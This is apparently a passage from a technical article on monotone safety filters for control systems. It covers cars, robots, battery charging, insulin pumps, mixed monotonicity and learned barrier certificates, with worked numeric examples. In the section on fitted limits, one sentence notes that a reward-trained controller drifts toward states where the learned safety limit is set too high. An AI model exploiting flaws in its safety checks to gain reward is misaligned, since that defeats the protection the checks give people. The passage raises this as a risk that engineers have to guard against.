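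The formula is monotone in the robot's speed v because none of its terms decreases as v increases. A faster robot travels farther before it stops and takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to come closer. Manufacturers measure the stopping distance by testing their robots at several speeds, loads and arm extensions.

The formula assumes that a robot at rest is harmless. But a robot that stops with someone's hand between its arm and a table can keep the hand trapped. Zero speed is then the worst choice if the arm could back away, and cutting the power may leave the brakes locked. Installations therefore need a way to free a trapped person, such as moving the arm by hand. Even before contact, if the planned path leads away from the person, moving faster increases the distance between them, so a limit that ignores direction slows the robot for no benefit. Monotonicity in speed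 holds only while the robot is moving towards someone and has not yet touched them.

### Battery charging

For a lithium-ion battery, the input is the charging current, and a smaller current is safer. Most chargers follow a simple rule called constant-current–constant-voltage. They apply the highest permitted current until the cell reaches its voltage limit, then lower the current just enough to stay at that limit. More elaborate chargers add other limits, such as one on temperature, and always apply the largest current that satisfies all of them.

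The limits come from a model of the cell. In the simplest one, an equivalent circuit, the cell's voltage is

V = U(x₁) + x₂ + … + xₙ + R₀u,

where x₁ is the state of charge, U is the voltage the cell would have at rest, the other states are voltages that build up while current flows, and R₀ is a resistance. The largest current that respects a voltage limit V_max is

u ≤ (V_max − U(x₁) − x₂ − … − xₙ) / R₀.

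With 0.2 volts to spare and a resistance of 0.02 ohms, the charger may apply up to 10 amperes. As the cell fills, U rises and the current limit falls. A charger that holds its current constant between updates needs a slightly lower limit, because the voltage keeps rising until the next update.

Drummond, Courtier and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained optimal control of monotone systems with applications to battery fast-charging*, checked several common battery models for monotonicity. The equivalent circuit model is monotone, and so is a standard model of lithium diffusing through electrode particles, although a reduced version of the diffusion model needs the sign of one state flipped first. Monotonicity also depends on how the particle is divided into points for computation. Simple finite differences preserve monotonicity, but other schemes may not.

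The usual heat equation is monotone only when the current is nonnegative. Current through a resistance heats the cell in either direction, so raising the input from −10 amperes (discharge) to zero reduces the heating. The lowest input in the order must therefore be zero current.

Lithium plating sets another limit on the current. If the current is too high for the state of the anode, lithium metal collects on the anode's surface, which ages the cell and can cause an internal short circuit and possibly a fire. Models detailed enough to predict plating are currently too complex for a proof of monotonicity. Drummond and colleagues use a look-up table, computed by other researchers from such a model, that gives the permitted current for each concentration of lithium at the particle surface. Everywhere on the table's boundary, raising either the current or the concentration leads to plating, so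 the permitted current falls as the concentration rises. This supports monotonicity, but it is evidence from one computed table and weaker than a proof.

Temperature is the difficult variable because no order on it suits all three limits. A higher temperature is worse for the limit on overheating but better for the limits on voltage and plating. Charging heats the cell, and a warm cell usually has less resistance and a lower risk of plating. If heating lowers the resistance in the example from 0.02 to 0.015 ohms, the voltage limit allows 13.3 amperes instead of 10. A current limit that is safe in a warm cell can therefore be too high for the same cell when it is cold.

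This loss is tolerable for a filter. In a given state, more current still immediately raises the voltage and the risk of plating, and zero current stays safe in all these models. Each state therefore has an upper bound on the current, but the charger has to compute it for the cell's actual temperature.

Drummond and colleagues explain that in a battery pack, cells connected in series keep monotonicity, and the weakest cell sets the limit for all of them. Cells in parallel may lose it because current can flow back and forth between them. If the cells are nearly identical, the current splits evenly and the pack may again behave like one large cell.

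A monotone model does not guarantee that charging at the limit is the fastest strategy. The first version of the paper by Drummond and colleagues claimed this, but they later found an error and withdrew the claim. Their corrected result shows only that an optimal charge cannot end with a period in which it reaches no limit. *Bang-Ride Optimal Control* (Shi, Sass and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract monotone system with two states in which always applying the largest permitted input is a poor strategy. This strategy raises both states early, which soon tightens the limit, and the quantity to be maximised ends at 0.34, compared with 0.94 for the best strategy, which waits.

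Shi and colleagues prove that the largest input satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum if, among other things, a higher state never tightens the limits. They point out that a higher state can tighten many practical limits, including the voltage limit above. Chargers use the rule anyway because it takes little computation. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that finding an optimal charge by gradient descent with one detailed model would take a single processor between 6 and 80 years, whereas following the limits takes one simulation. None of this affects safety, since the bound is valid whether or not charging at it is fastest.

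### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. The control input is the delivery rate or the dose size. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that the person loses consciousness, and a smaller dose is always safer in this respect.

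The bound has to account for insulin the pump has already delivered, because insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and acts for several hours. A controller that used only the present glucose level would detect no change after a dose, give another, and repeat this until the doses took effect together.

Pumps therefore keep an estimate of the active insulin, called insulin on board. If G is the present glucose level, G_min the lowest acceptable one and F the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose, a simple limit on the next dose is

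u ≤ (G − G_min)/F − (insulin on board).

If glucose is 180 mg/dL, the minimum is 80, the factor is 50 mg/dL per unit and 1.2 units are still active, the pump may deliver up to 0.8 units. The formula leaves out food and assumes the pump's steady background delivery balances the glucose released by the liver. If the right-hand side is negative, predicted glucose falls below the minimum even with a dose of zero. The pump cannot remove insulin, so the person has to eat something.

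The usual physiological models support the assumption that more insulin leads to lower glucose. Insulin moves from the skin to the blood and then lowers glucose, with no feedback loop that could reverse this effect. In the body, however, low glucose can trigger the release of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose again, which adds a negative feedback loop. A larger dose may then be followed by higher glucose some hours later, although the dangerous low comes first. This glucagon response is often weak in long-standing type 1 diabetes.

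The numbers in the bound are less certain than its direction. The factor F varies between people and times of day, and clinicians estimate it from a patient's records. The duration of insulin action is often just a pump setting. If a person received 3 units two hours ago and the pump assumes that insulin fades at a steady rate, it counts 1.8 units as still active with a duration of five hours, but only 1 unit with three hours. Shortening the setting from five hours to three therefore raises the limit by 0.8 units without changing the amount of insulin in the body.

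The larger exception is that too little insulin is also harmful. Without insulin, glucose rises, the body burns fat instead of glucose, and acids build up in the blood. This condition, ketoacidosis, can develop within hours of a pump stopping and can be fatal. The upper bound on insulin protects only against low glucose, and the fallback of zero delivery is safe only for a limited time. For this reason, some pumps that suspend delivery when glucose is low resume it after two hours.

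### What is derived, measured and agreed

The five rules rest on different mixtures of proof, data and agreement.

| System | Derived from a model | Measured or estimated | Set by convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Less acceleration leaves the car slower and farther back | Response time, own braking ability | Hardest braking expected of the leader; duty of the rear car |
| Trains | The same, on any gradient | Braking on dry and wet rails | Required confidence level |
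| Robots | A faster arm needs more room and time to stop | Stopping time and distance | Walking speed of 1.6 m/s; a robot at rest counts as harmless |
| Batteries | Order in circuit, diffusion and heat models | Resistance; the plating table comes from a detailed simulation | Voltage and temperature limits |
| Insulin | More insulin lowers glucose | Effect of one unit on each person | Duration of action in the pump's settings; low glucose as the only danger |

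Models usually show the direction in which an input acts, but rarely how strongly it acts. The value of the bound therefore depends on measurements, and an error in them can make a correct rule unsafe. Which harms count is a matter of convention. This deserves the most suspicion, because no test of the model can reveal a harm that the safety requirement leaves out. For example, if a robot's safety requirement mentions only contact with a moving arm, a proof that less speed is safer doesn't cover trapped hands.

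Four of the five exceptions occur at or near the lowest input: full braking in front of another car, full braking on slippery rails, a robot at rest against a person, and an insulin pump that delivers nothing. Only the battery can tolerate its lowest input indefinitely. Since the filter also falls back on the lowest input, an engineer has to examine that input separately, including how long the system can hold it. A car needs full braking for a few seconds until it stops, but a person can't go without insulin overnight.

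## What can be done when safety is not monotone in the input?

If too little input is also dangerous, as with insulin, an upper bound alone can't keep the system safe, and the lowest input may be the wrong fallback. The same difficulty arises when two goals need opposite inputs, when an input acts first in one direction and then in the other, and when the response to the input has a peak. Engineers can sometimes add a lower bound or restate the problem to make it monotone. Otherwise, they can use mixed monotonicity, which bounds the effect of a range of inputs at once.

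### Two goals that need opposite inputs

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses the path of oncoming traffic. Its torque needs an upper limit if it waits and a lower limit if it goes first. In the version Sonmez and colleagues study, the conflict zone extends 10 metres either side of the crossing point, and two cars must never be in it together. Minimum torque is safest for waiting and maximum torque for going first, so the two requirements are monotone in opposite directions.

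With two oncoming cars, the turning car may have to wait for the first and go ahead of the second. Suppose it is 20 metres from the zone, drives at 8 m/s and holds a constant acceleration a. The first oncoming car leaves the zone after two seconds, so the turning car may cover at most 20 metres by then. This gives 16 + 2a ≤ 20, or a ≤ 2 m/s². The second enters after four seconds. The turning car must have covered 40 metres by then, so 32 + 8a ≥ 40, or a ≥ 1 m/s². Any acceleration between 1 and 2 m/s² is safe.

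If the second car arrives after three seconds instead, the turning car must accelerate at 3.6 m/s² or more to pass ahead of it, but still at no more than 2 m/s² to stay behind the first. A car that can accelerate at 4 m/s² could meet either requirement alone but not both. Even if it braked first and accelerated later, it would still be about four metres short of the far side when the second car arrived, so it has to wait for both cars.

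Sonmez and colleagues use a controller that checks each predicted state against two sets, one for waiting and one for going. They do not claim that the states in both sets form a controlled invariant set. That would require a single input that keeps the car in both sets, and such an input might not exist.

### An effect that changes direction

When cold water enters a boiler, the water level can first fall, as steam bubbles collapse, and then rise. Engineers call this an inverse response. In a simple model, an input u adds −u to the output at the next step and 3u at the step after, and the output must stay at or below 2. If the output starts at zero and the controller applies u once, followed by zero, the next two outputs are −u and 3u. The limit requires u ≥ −2 for the first and u ≤ 2/3 for the second, so a single upper limit on the output puts both a lower and an upper bound on the input.

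The lowest input is also no longer a safe fallback. If the controller holds the input at 1, the output stays at −1 + 3 = 2, exactly at the limit. If it then cuts the input to zero, the next output is 3, which exceeds the limit. In general, after a previous input p, the next output is 3p − u, so u must be at least 3p − 2 to stay within it.

The upper bound depends on what the controller may do later. If the controller can choose its later inputs freely within the actuator's range, it may apply up to 1 now, because it can hold that input forever. If it applied more than 1, each later input would have to exceed 1 by at least three times as much as the previous one did, and the actuator would soon reach its limit.

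### Unsafe inputs between safe ones

Some turbines vibrate dangerously at a certain speed but run smoothly below and above it. A system whose next state is 2u − u² behaves similarly when the input u ranges from 0 to 2. The next state is 0 at both ends of the range and peaks at 1 in the middle. If the next state must not exceed 0.9, inputs up to about 0.68 and from about 1.32 upwards are safe, and those in between are not.

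The two-input check in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* would miss unsafe inputs that lie between the two it tests. The paper warns that such inputs may exist if the input's effect reverses direction within the range, or if actuator dynamics or disturbance-dependent feedback change the order of the resulting states.

### A lower and an upper bound together

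If the safe inputs still form an interval, the filter needs only a second bound, ℓ(x), below which inputs are unsafe. It then applies

max(ℓ(x), min(u, ū(x))).

Bisection can find both bounds of the safe interval, but it has to start from a safe input. In the monotone case, it can start from the lowest input. When safety is not monotone, the engineer needs another source for a safe input, such as a backup controller. This method does not work for the turbine, whose safe speeds form two separate ranges.

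If both bounds come from the K* of the complete requirement, they cannot cross inside it, since every state there has at least one safe input. They can cross if each comes from a separate calculation, as in the left turn. The direct solution is to rerun the fixed-point iteration, starting from the intersection of the two sets. This takes much more computation. Sonmez and colleagues use a grid of 10¹⁰ cells for each phase, and a combined grid at the same resolution would have 10¹⁴. The two phases also have no common order that would let the program skip most of the cells.

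A simpler solution is to decide in advance which goal to drop. In the left turn, the car can give up going ahead of the second car without endangering anyone, provided it does so while it can still stop before the zone. If both bounds protect against harm, the engineer has to compare the harms, and the filter no longer guarantees safety in states where the bounds cross.

### A separate bound for each phase

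A controller can also treat waiting and going as separate modes, each with its own invariant set, bound and fallback. It switches safely if it enters a mode only when the state is already in that mode's set. While the car waits, its torque must stay below two upper bounds, one for each oncoming car, so the filter uses the smaller. The car may switch to going once the first oncoming car has left the zone and the waiting car's state is in the set for going ahead of the second. From then on, the filter applies a lower bound on torque, with maximum torque as the fallback.

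The car can return to waiting only while its state is in the waiting set. At 8 m/s, with brakes that achieve 6 m/s², it needs 5.3 metres to stop, so it can do so until it is 5.3 metres from the zone.

This rule prevents some safe turns. In the example where the second car arrives after four seconds, the turning car could get through safely with a steady acceleration between 1 and 2 m/s², but it would have to commit to the turn before the first oncoming car had left. If it must remain able to stop until the first car has left, it can't clear the zone in time, even with its full acceleration of 4 m/s², and has to wait for both cars to pass.

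### A different variable or a smaller range

For the system 2u − u², safety depends only on how far the input u is from 1. We can define a new input w = 1 − |u − 1|, which measures how close u is to this worst value. The next state is then 2w − w², which rises as w goes from 0 to 1, so the limit of 0.9 becomes a single upper bound, w ≤ 0.68. The filter can convert w back into whichever safe value of u is closer to the proposed one. This change of variable doesn't help when a turbine has to cross a range of unsafe speeds, because the turbine must pass through every speed in between.

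If the input's effect reverses between states, as when a wing twists so far that a flap works backwards, the engineer can flip the sign of the input in the affected states. The filter must then identify those states reliably, because an error near the boundary would turn an upper bound into a lower one.

For the inverse response, limiting the input to between 0 and 2/3 is enough to keep the output safe. The next output, 3p − u, then never exceeds 2, and zero is again a safe fallback. The limit reduces performance, because the highest output the system can hold steadily falls from 2 to 4/3.

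### Mixed monotonicity

A system is mixed monotone if we can separate its dynamics into an increasing and a decreasing part. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, describes the method for continuous and discrete time. Let v stand for everything that determines the next state f(v), including the state, input and disturbance. A decomposition function g(v, v̂) takes two copies of these quantities and has three properties:

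- g(v, v) = f(v);
- g never falls when v rises;
- g never rises when v̂ rises.

If v lies between a and b, the three properties together give

g(a, b) ≤ f(v) ≤ g(b, a).

Two evaluations of g therefore bound the next state for every v in the range. Fingerhut and colleagues obtain a special case of this bound by subtracting one monotone network from another.

For 2u − u², a simple decomposition function is g(u, û) = 2u − û². For inputs from 0.5 to 1, the lower bound is g(0.5, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0 and the upper bound is g(1, 0.5) = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. These bounds are wider than the true range, 0.75 to 1, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of u separately, as interval arithmetic does.

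Splitting the range reduces this error. For inputs from 0.5 to 0.75, the next state is guaranteed to lie between about 0.44 and 1.25, and for inputs from 0.75 to 1, between 0.5 and about 1.44. The combined interval is therefore about 0.44 to 1.44. If the next state must not exceed 1.5, this proves that all these inputs are safe, which the calculation over the unsplit range could not do. Halving the pieces again also halves the excess width, as does each further halving.

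To look several steps ahead, we apply the same idea to a doubled system whose state consists of the lower corner a and upper corner b of a box of states. At each step, g(a, b) gives the new lower corner and g(b, a) gives the new upper corner, with the input and disturbance at the corresponding ends of their ranges. The doubled system has twice as many state variables but no uncertainty, and it is monotone if we reverse the order on b. Simulating it once gives, for every step, a box that is certain to contain the real state.

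Coogan applies the continuous-time version to three vehicles in a row that adjust their speed to their neighbours both ahead and behind. A longer gap makes the follower speed up, which shortens the gap, so the signed graph has a loop with one minus sign and the system is not monotone. The model has five state variables (three speeds and two gaps), so the doubled system has ten. A single run of the doubled system shows that, for any disturbance within the limits, the vehicles do not collide before time 2.25.

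The main difficulty is finding a good g. Coogan gives a method that works when bounds on the derivatives of f are known. For inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, the slope of 2u − u² is never below −1, so adding u − û produces a valid decomposition function, g(u, û) = 2u − u² + (u − û). This function bounds the next state between −0.25 and 1.75, which is tighter than the −1.25 to 2.75 given by 2u − û². The true range is 0.75 to 1.

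Under mild conditions, every system has a tightest decomposition function, which takes the true minimum and maximum of f over the range. Almost every system is therefore mixed monotone, and the practical question is whether one can compute a tight enough g. Coogan notes that formulas for the tightest function are usually split into cases, and that the number of cases generally grows exponentially with the number of variables.

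### A runtime filter for mixed monotone systems

*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) builds a runtime filter on this idea. The filter works in continuous time and, in its basic version, keeps the state in a box. It evaluates the decomposition function at the current state, with the disturbance at its extremes, to find the lowest and highest rates at which each variable could change. It then applies a barrier condition to each face of the box.

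If the input enters these rates linearly, each face adds one linear inequality in u to the usual quadratic program. With a single input, each face that constrains u sets either an upper or a lower bound, so the filter again keeps u between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

The number of inequalities does not depend on the number of disturbances. An ordinary barrier condition must hold for every possible disturbance, which can mean infinitely many inequalities. An earlier filter for mixed monotone systems needed only finitely many, but it had to simulate the doubled system at every step. The new filter evaluates the decomposition function without simulation.

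Abate and colleagues test the filter on a system with two state variables, two inputs and a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂ + u₁ + d³

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₂³ − x₁ + u₂ − d

Raising x₂ raises the rate of x₁, but raising x₁ lowers the rate of x₂, so the system is not monotone. The safe set is an octagon, the overlap of a square from −1 to 1 in each variable and the same square turned by 45 degrees. At the middle of its right-hand edge, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the highest possible rate of x₁ is −2 + u₁ + 0.125. This rate must not be positive, so the filter requires u₁ ≤ 1.875. At the middle of the left-hand edge, it requires u₁ ≥ −1.875. Before filtering, the controller's initial input is u₁ = 6, which would push the state out of the octagon.

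The filter in this test receives a region that contains the state instead of the exact state. In a simulation of 150 steps, the state stayed inside the octagon even when part of that region lay outside it. Each optimisation took 0.0029 seconds on average on a 2017 laptop, less than the simulation's time step of 0.005 seconds.

This test favours the filter because each state variable has its own input and the inputs have no limits. The guarantee requires every safe state to have at least one input that satisfies all the inequalities, which Abate and colleagues confirmed numerically for the octagon. With limited actuators, or one input for several variables, the upper and lower bounds could cross. The theory also assumes that the input changes continuously, so a digital controller would need an extra margin, as with other barrier functions.

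Their other example verifies a fixed controller for a spacecraft flying near another one in orbit. The two variables measure how far the spacecraft deviates from a path it could repeat without thrust. The calculation shows that the state stays in a chosen box if the box contains the disturbance range. But the model is already monotone in these variables, so the example doesn't test what mixed monotonicity adds.

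### The price in conservatism

A loose decomposition function can make a filter reject safe inputs, or fail to confirm that any useful region is safe. Abate and Coogan study this problem for systems with a fixed controller in *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*. They test whether a system stays in a given box by evaluating the doubled system at the box's corners. With the tightest decomposition function, the box passes exactly when the system can never leave it. With any looser function, a safe box may fail the test. Computing the tightest function generally requires solving a hard optimisation problem for every pair of corners.

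An alternative is to split the input range into pieces and check each one separately. In the example 2u − u², showing that inputs from 0.5 to 1 keep the next state at or below 1.2 requires five equal pieces with the simple decomposition function. As with branch and bound, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Even the tightest function loses accuracy over several steps, because the method replaces the true set of states with a box at each step. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the starting set is an upright square centred there. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and each later step widens the box by the same factor. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square. A filter that checks only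 the current rates of change avoids this accumulation.

A change of coordinates can help when an upright box fits the safe region badly. Abate and Coogan show this for a five-state model of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under a fixed feedback controller. They choose new axes along the directions in which a linear approximation of the controlled system decays, and find a region that the quadrotor never leaves. This region is a slanted box in the original coordinates. The example includes no disturbance.

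The width of the guaranteed box also depends on how well the engineer knows the dynamics. In *Efficient Learning of Hyperrectangular Invariant Sets using Gaussian Processes*, Cao, Bloch and Coogan (2022) treat an unknown part of the model, such as a force that varies with position, as a disturbance with state-dependent limits. They prove that tighter limits never enlarge the box. They estimate the limits from measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's values and their uncertainty. More data can therefore make the filter less restrictive, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

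## How is the bound learned from data?

The calculations of ū(x) described so far rely on a trusted model. Without one, engineers can run trials, either on the machine itself or in a simulator whose code is too complicated to analyse. Monotonicity makes each trial more informative, because a result in one state also applies to every lower state or every higher one.

### What one trial proves about other states

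A trial begins in a state xᵢ, applies an input uᵢ for one step and then applies the fallback input. If the system stays safe, uᵢ is safe in xᵢ and in every lower state, since ū never rises as the state rises. If the system violates the requirement, uᵢ is unsafe in xᵢ and in every higher state. A set of trials therefore confines ū(x) to a bracket:

max{uᵢ : trial i was safe and x ≤ xᵢ} ≤ ū(x) < min{uⱼ : trial j was unsafe and xⱼ ≤ x}.

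Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has been tested twice. Braking at 2 m/s² from a gap of 40 metres was safe, and accelerating at 4 m/s² from a gap of 50 metres was not. A gap of 45 metres is longer than 40, so braking at 2 m/s² is safe there too, and it is shorter than 50, so accelerating at 4 m/s² is unsafe. The highest safe acceleration at 45 metres is therefore between −2 and 4 m/s², and the true value is 0.9. A filter can rely only on the lower end of that range, so it would make the car brake at 2 m/s² even though it could safely accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s².

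A third trial at 45 metres, using the midpoint of 1 m/s², would fail and narrow the bracket to between −2 and 1 m/s². A trial from 50 metres at 22 m/s would give no information about this state, because the order does not rank the two states.

Each trial continues with full braking because whether an input is safe depends on the whole future after it. If the car braked only gently afterwards, a crash would not prove the input unsafe, since harder braking might have prevented it. The result also depends on the disturbance, which here is the leader's behavior. A single collision proves an input unsafe if the leader stayed within its limits, but a trial without a collision proves the input safe only if the leader did the worst it could within those limits.

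Monotonicity extends a wrong label to other states just as it does a correct one. If someone records 4 m/s² as safe at a gap of 40 metres, the filter will allow it at every longer gap at that speed, although it is safe only from 50.8 metres. The failed trial at 50 metres contradicts this record, because an input that is safe at 40 metres must also be safe at 50. A program can search the data for such contradictions, but it can't determine which of the two labels is wrong, and it would not detect this error without the trial at 50 metres.

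The number of trials grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 20 levels each for gap and speed, there are 400 states to test. Seven trials in each state narrow a range of 10 m/s² to less than 0.1, for a total of 2,800 trials. With five state variables, there are 3.2 million states and 22.4 million trials. Results from neighbouring states reduce the number of trials needed, but it still grows as quickly. Random trials are even less efficient, because a safe trial helps in a new state only if it was at least as high in every variable, and with many variables, random states are rarely comparable.

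### Recording the next state

Engineers can get more from a trial if they record where the system went. Suppose the car brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, starting at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres. It ends at 19 m/s with 30.25 metres left. In a monotone system, a car that starts with at least that gap and at most that speed, and brakes at least as hard, will end with a gap of at least 30.25 metres and a speed of at most 19 m/s. Many such records give a pessimistic model, and the fixed-point iteration for K* can run on it.

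The same records also give an optimistic model, which can rule inputs out. Accelerating at 4 m/s² from 50 metres away leaves the car travelling at 22 m/s, 39.5 metres from the obstacle. From 45 metres, the same acceleration can only lead to the same result or a worse one. A car known to need 40.3 metres to stop from 22 m/s will therefore crash, so 4 m/s² is unsafe at 45 metres. The engineers can find this out on an empty road with an imaginary obstacle.

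Saoud and colleagues extend their pair of finite models, one pessimistic and one optimistic, to this setting and build both from a finite set of points sampled from a system's trajectories. They also show how to control the difference between the models built from data and those built from equations, with deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. They note that earlier data-driven models of monotone systems did not provide such a pair, so a failed search did not prove that the real system had no controller.

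If there are disturbances, the pessimistic model must cover the worst one. Data recorded behind a vehicle driving at a steady speed does not bound what happens when that vehicle brakes, so the engineers must either create the worst disturbance while collecting data or add a margin for it.

### Fitting a function to simulated limits

A simulator may be accurate enough to find ū(x) by bisection but too slow to use while the controller runs. Engineers can then run the bisections in advance at a few thousand sampled states and fit a function û to the results. If û is a small neural network, evaluating it takes well under a millisecond.

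Since ū falls as the state rises, û should too. One way to ensure this is to take a network that is monotone by construction and reverse the sign of its output. This prevents the fitted limit from rising as the car gets closer to the obstacle, a mistake an ordinary network can make between two training points even if it fits both perfectly.

Ordinary regression penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but a limit that is too high can cause a crash, while one that is too low only reduces performance somewhat. The training loss can therefore penalize overestimates more heavily, for example by 19 per unit, compared with 1 per unit for underestimates. Lowering every output slightly then reduces the loss at each state with an overestimate by 19 times as much as it raises the loss at each of the others. These changes balance when one state in twenty has an overestimate, so training settles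 near that rate unless the network fits the data so well that hardly any error remains.

To reduce the rate further, the engineers can measure the errors û(x) − ū(x) in states held out from training, and subtract a margin from û. With 999 such states, they sort the errors and use the 990th smallest as the margin. If a new state comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the corrected limit is then at or below ū with at least 99 per cent probability. This technique, called split conformal prediction, works for any network, but a badly trained one will need a large margin. A lower error probability requires more data, and one in a million requires at least 999,999 held-out states.

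### Why a good average is not enough

The 99 per cent is an average over states. Suppose one held-out state in a hundred combines a high speed with a short gap, and the corrected limit is too high in all of these states and correct everywhere else. The limit then meets the target but fails in every emergency. A filter also uses its limit many times a minute, so even a small error rate soon produces an error.

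The distribution of states also changes once the filter is in use. For example, recordings of human drivers contain few states near the limit, but a learned controller rewarded for arriving early will spend much of its time there. If the controller continues training with the filter in place, it also gets more reward wherever û is too high, so training steers it towards those states. Collecting new calibration data with the filter running fixes this only until someone changes the controller again.

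### Testing a fitted limit at the corners of boxes

If û is monotone, a finite number of tests can replace the average with a guarantee for every state. Divide the states into boxes, and let p be the lower corner of a box and q its upper corner. For every state x in the box,

û(x) ≤ û(p) and ū(q) ≤ ū(x).

If û(p) ≤ ū(q), the fitted limit is safe throughout the box. The engineers need to know the true limit only at the upper corners, and they can lower û or split the box wherever this inequality fails.

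This guarantee reduces performance if the boxes are large. In the box with gaps between 40 and 45 metres and speeds between 19 and 20 m/s, the upper corner is 40 metres at 20 m/s, where the limit is −1.9 m/s². The test also requires û to stay at or below −1.9 m/s² at the lower corner, 45 metres at 19 m/s, where the car could safely accelerate at 3.1 m/s². With boxes of half a metre by 0.1 m/s, the loss at the corresponding corner falls from 5 to 0.5 m/s². Covering gaps of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s takes 600 of the large boxes or 60,000 of the small ones. With more state variables, the number of boxes grows as fast as the number of trials did.

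### Raising the limit on the real system

Bisection finds the largest safe input by also trying unsafe ones, which is fine in a simulator but not on a real car. There, engineers have to start from an input known to be safe and raise it in steps. Monotonicity alone never justifies a step up, because it only implies that inputs below the highest one found safe are also safe. Engineers also need to measure how much safety margin each trial left and know a limit on how fast that margin can shrink as the input rises.

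For the car, the margin m(u) is the gap that remains after half a second at acceleration u followed by full braking. If each additional 1 m/s² uses up at most L metres of this gap, then

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + m(uₖ)/L

is safe whenever uₖ was. At 20 m/s, with brakes that achieve 6 m/s² and an engine that achieves 4, L = 2 is large enough. At 45 metres the engineers can begin with −2 m/s², which the trial at 40 metres has shown to be safe. The car stops with 5.17 metres to spare, so the next trial may use −2 + 2.58 = 0.58 m/s². This leaves 0.61 metres and allows a trial at 0.89 m/s², which leaves 5 centimetres. After three trials without a collision, the engineers are within 0.03 m/s² of the true limit. If their measurements may be wrong by 10 centimetres, they subtract 10 centimetres from each reading and end up at most about 0.1 m/s² lower.

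The value of L has to come from knowledge of the brakes, since monotonicity does not determine it. L also has to hold for accelerations that nobody has tried yet.

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2022) studies a related problem with noisy measurements, such as finding the best of several drugs when both the benefit and the side effects rise with the dose. It guarantees that, with high probability, the algorithm never tries an unsafe dose during the search.

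### Learning a certificate from a simulator

Some researchers learn an invariant set first and derive the limits on the input from it. They represent the set by a barrier certificate, a function B that has low values where the system is safe. The certificate uses thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. B must be at most γ in every starting state and at least η in every unsafe state. From any state with B ≤ δ, some input must keep B ≤ δ at the next step.

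The states with B ≤ δ then form a controlled invariant set, which may be much smaller than K*. An input u is safe in such a state if B(f(x, u)) ≤ δ. If B rises with the state and the system is monotone, bisection finds an upper bound on the input, as it does with a table of K*, and each trial takes one simulator call.

Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates*, train a monotone network to serve as B when the dynamics are unknown but a simulator is available. They cover the states with boxes and test only the corners:

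- in boxes that cover the starting states, B must be at most γ at the upper corner;
- in boxes that cover unsafe states, B must exceed η at the lower corner;
- in every box, if B is at most δ at the lower corner, it must also be at most δ in the state that the system reaches from the upper corner.

Each state in a box lies between the two corners, so monotonicity extends the test results to the whole box. For a system with disturbances, the third test uses the highest disturbance values. For a system with a controller, a second monotone network computes the input, and the program trains both networks together. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that a network that passes the tests guarantees safety, but they report no experiments. Their training loss for systems with disturbances uses the lowest disturbance values instead of the highest, which looks like a mistake. This doesn't weaken the guarantee,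 because training stops only when the network passes the tests.

Alavi and colleagues develop this design further. They prove that if a monotone system is safe and its unsafe set contains every state above each of its points, then a monotone certificate exists, so searching only monotone functions does not rule out a certificate for such a system. They also replace the earlier loss, which measured the squared distance to the thresholds and so penalised a network even for values safely on the right side. The new loss is zero exactly when the network passes every test, so reaching zero proves that the network is a valid certificate.

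Their Max-Monotone Network takes the minimum of several small monotone networks, each of which has a single number as input. One network's input is the largest state variable, and each of the others takes the largest of several weighted sums with nonnegative weights. Alavi and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth monotone function on a box. The proof uses one small network for each point of a grid, so it doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough.

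### Looking many steps ahead

Alavi and colleagues also allow the third test to be applied K steps ahead instead of one. If B ≤ δ at K consecutive states of the run from a box's lower corner, then B ≤ δ must also hold at the state K steps after the box's upper corner.

Their smallest example shows why this helps. Traffic flows through two road segments, each with a density between 0 and 50. Both densities start at 10 or less, and a density above 40 is unsafe. The researchers use only four boxes, the largest of which runs from (0, 0) to (40, 40). Its lower corner is a starting state, so B is low there, and the one-step test (K = 1) requires B to be low one step after (40, 40) too. But at (40, 40) more traffic enters the first segment than can leave it, and the density rises to 41.7, which is unsafe. The test fails although no starting state leads to this jam. With K = 100, the test uses the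 state 100 steps later, when the jam has cleared and both densities are below 25. A network with five hidden units then passed all the tests after 0.05 seconds. With K = 1, the program had to split the boxes into 103,000.

This number depends more on how the program splits boxes than on how hard the problem is. One step of the traffic model takes the state (25, 25) to about (24.8, 24.8). By monotonicity, no state at or below (25, 25) can ever lead above it, so a single call to the simulator is enough to prove the system safe. If the program had split the boxes at 25, six boxes would have been enough for K = 1.

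The larger experiments have up to 13,659 state variables. The program also learned a controller in the oscillator examples, and it verified safety without one in the others.

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators on a 118-node power grid | 118 | 2 | 125 | 9.7 s |
| Oscillators on a 13,659-node power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
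| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Protein production by ribosomes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 3.9 hours |

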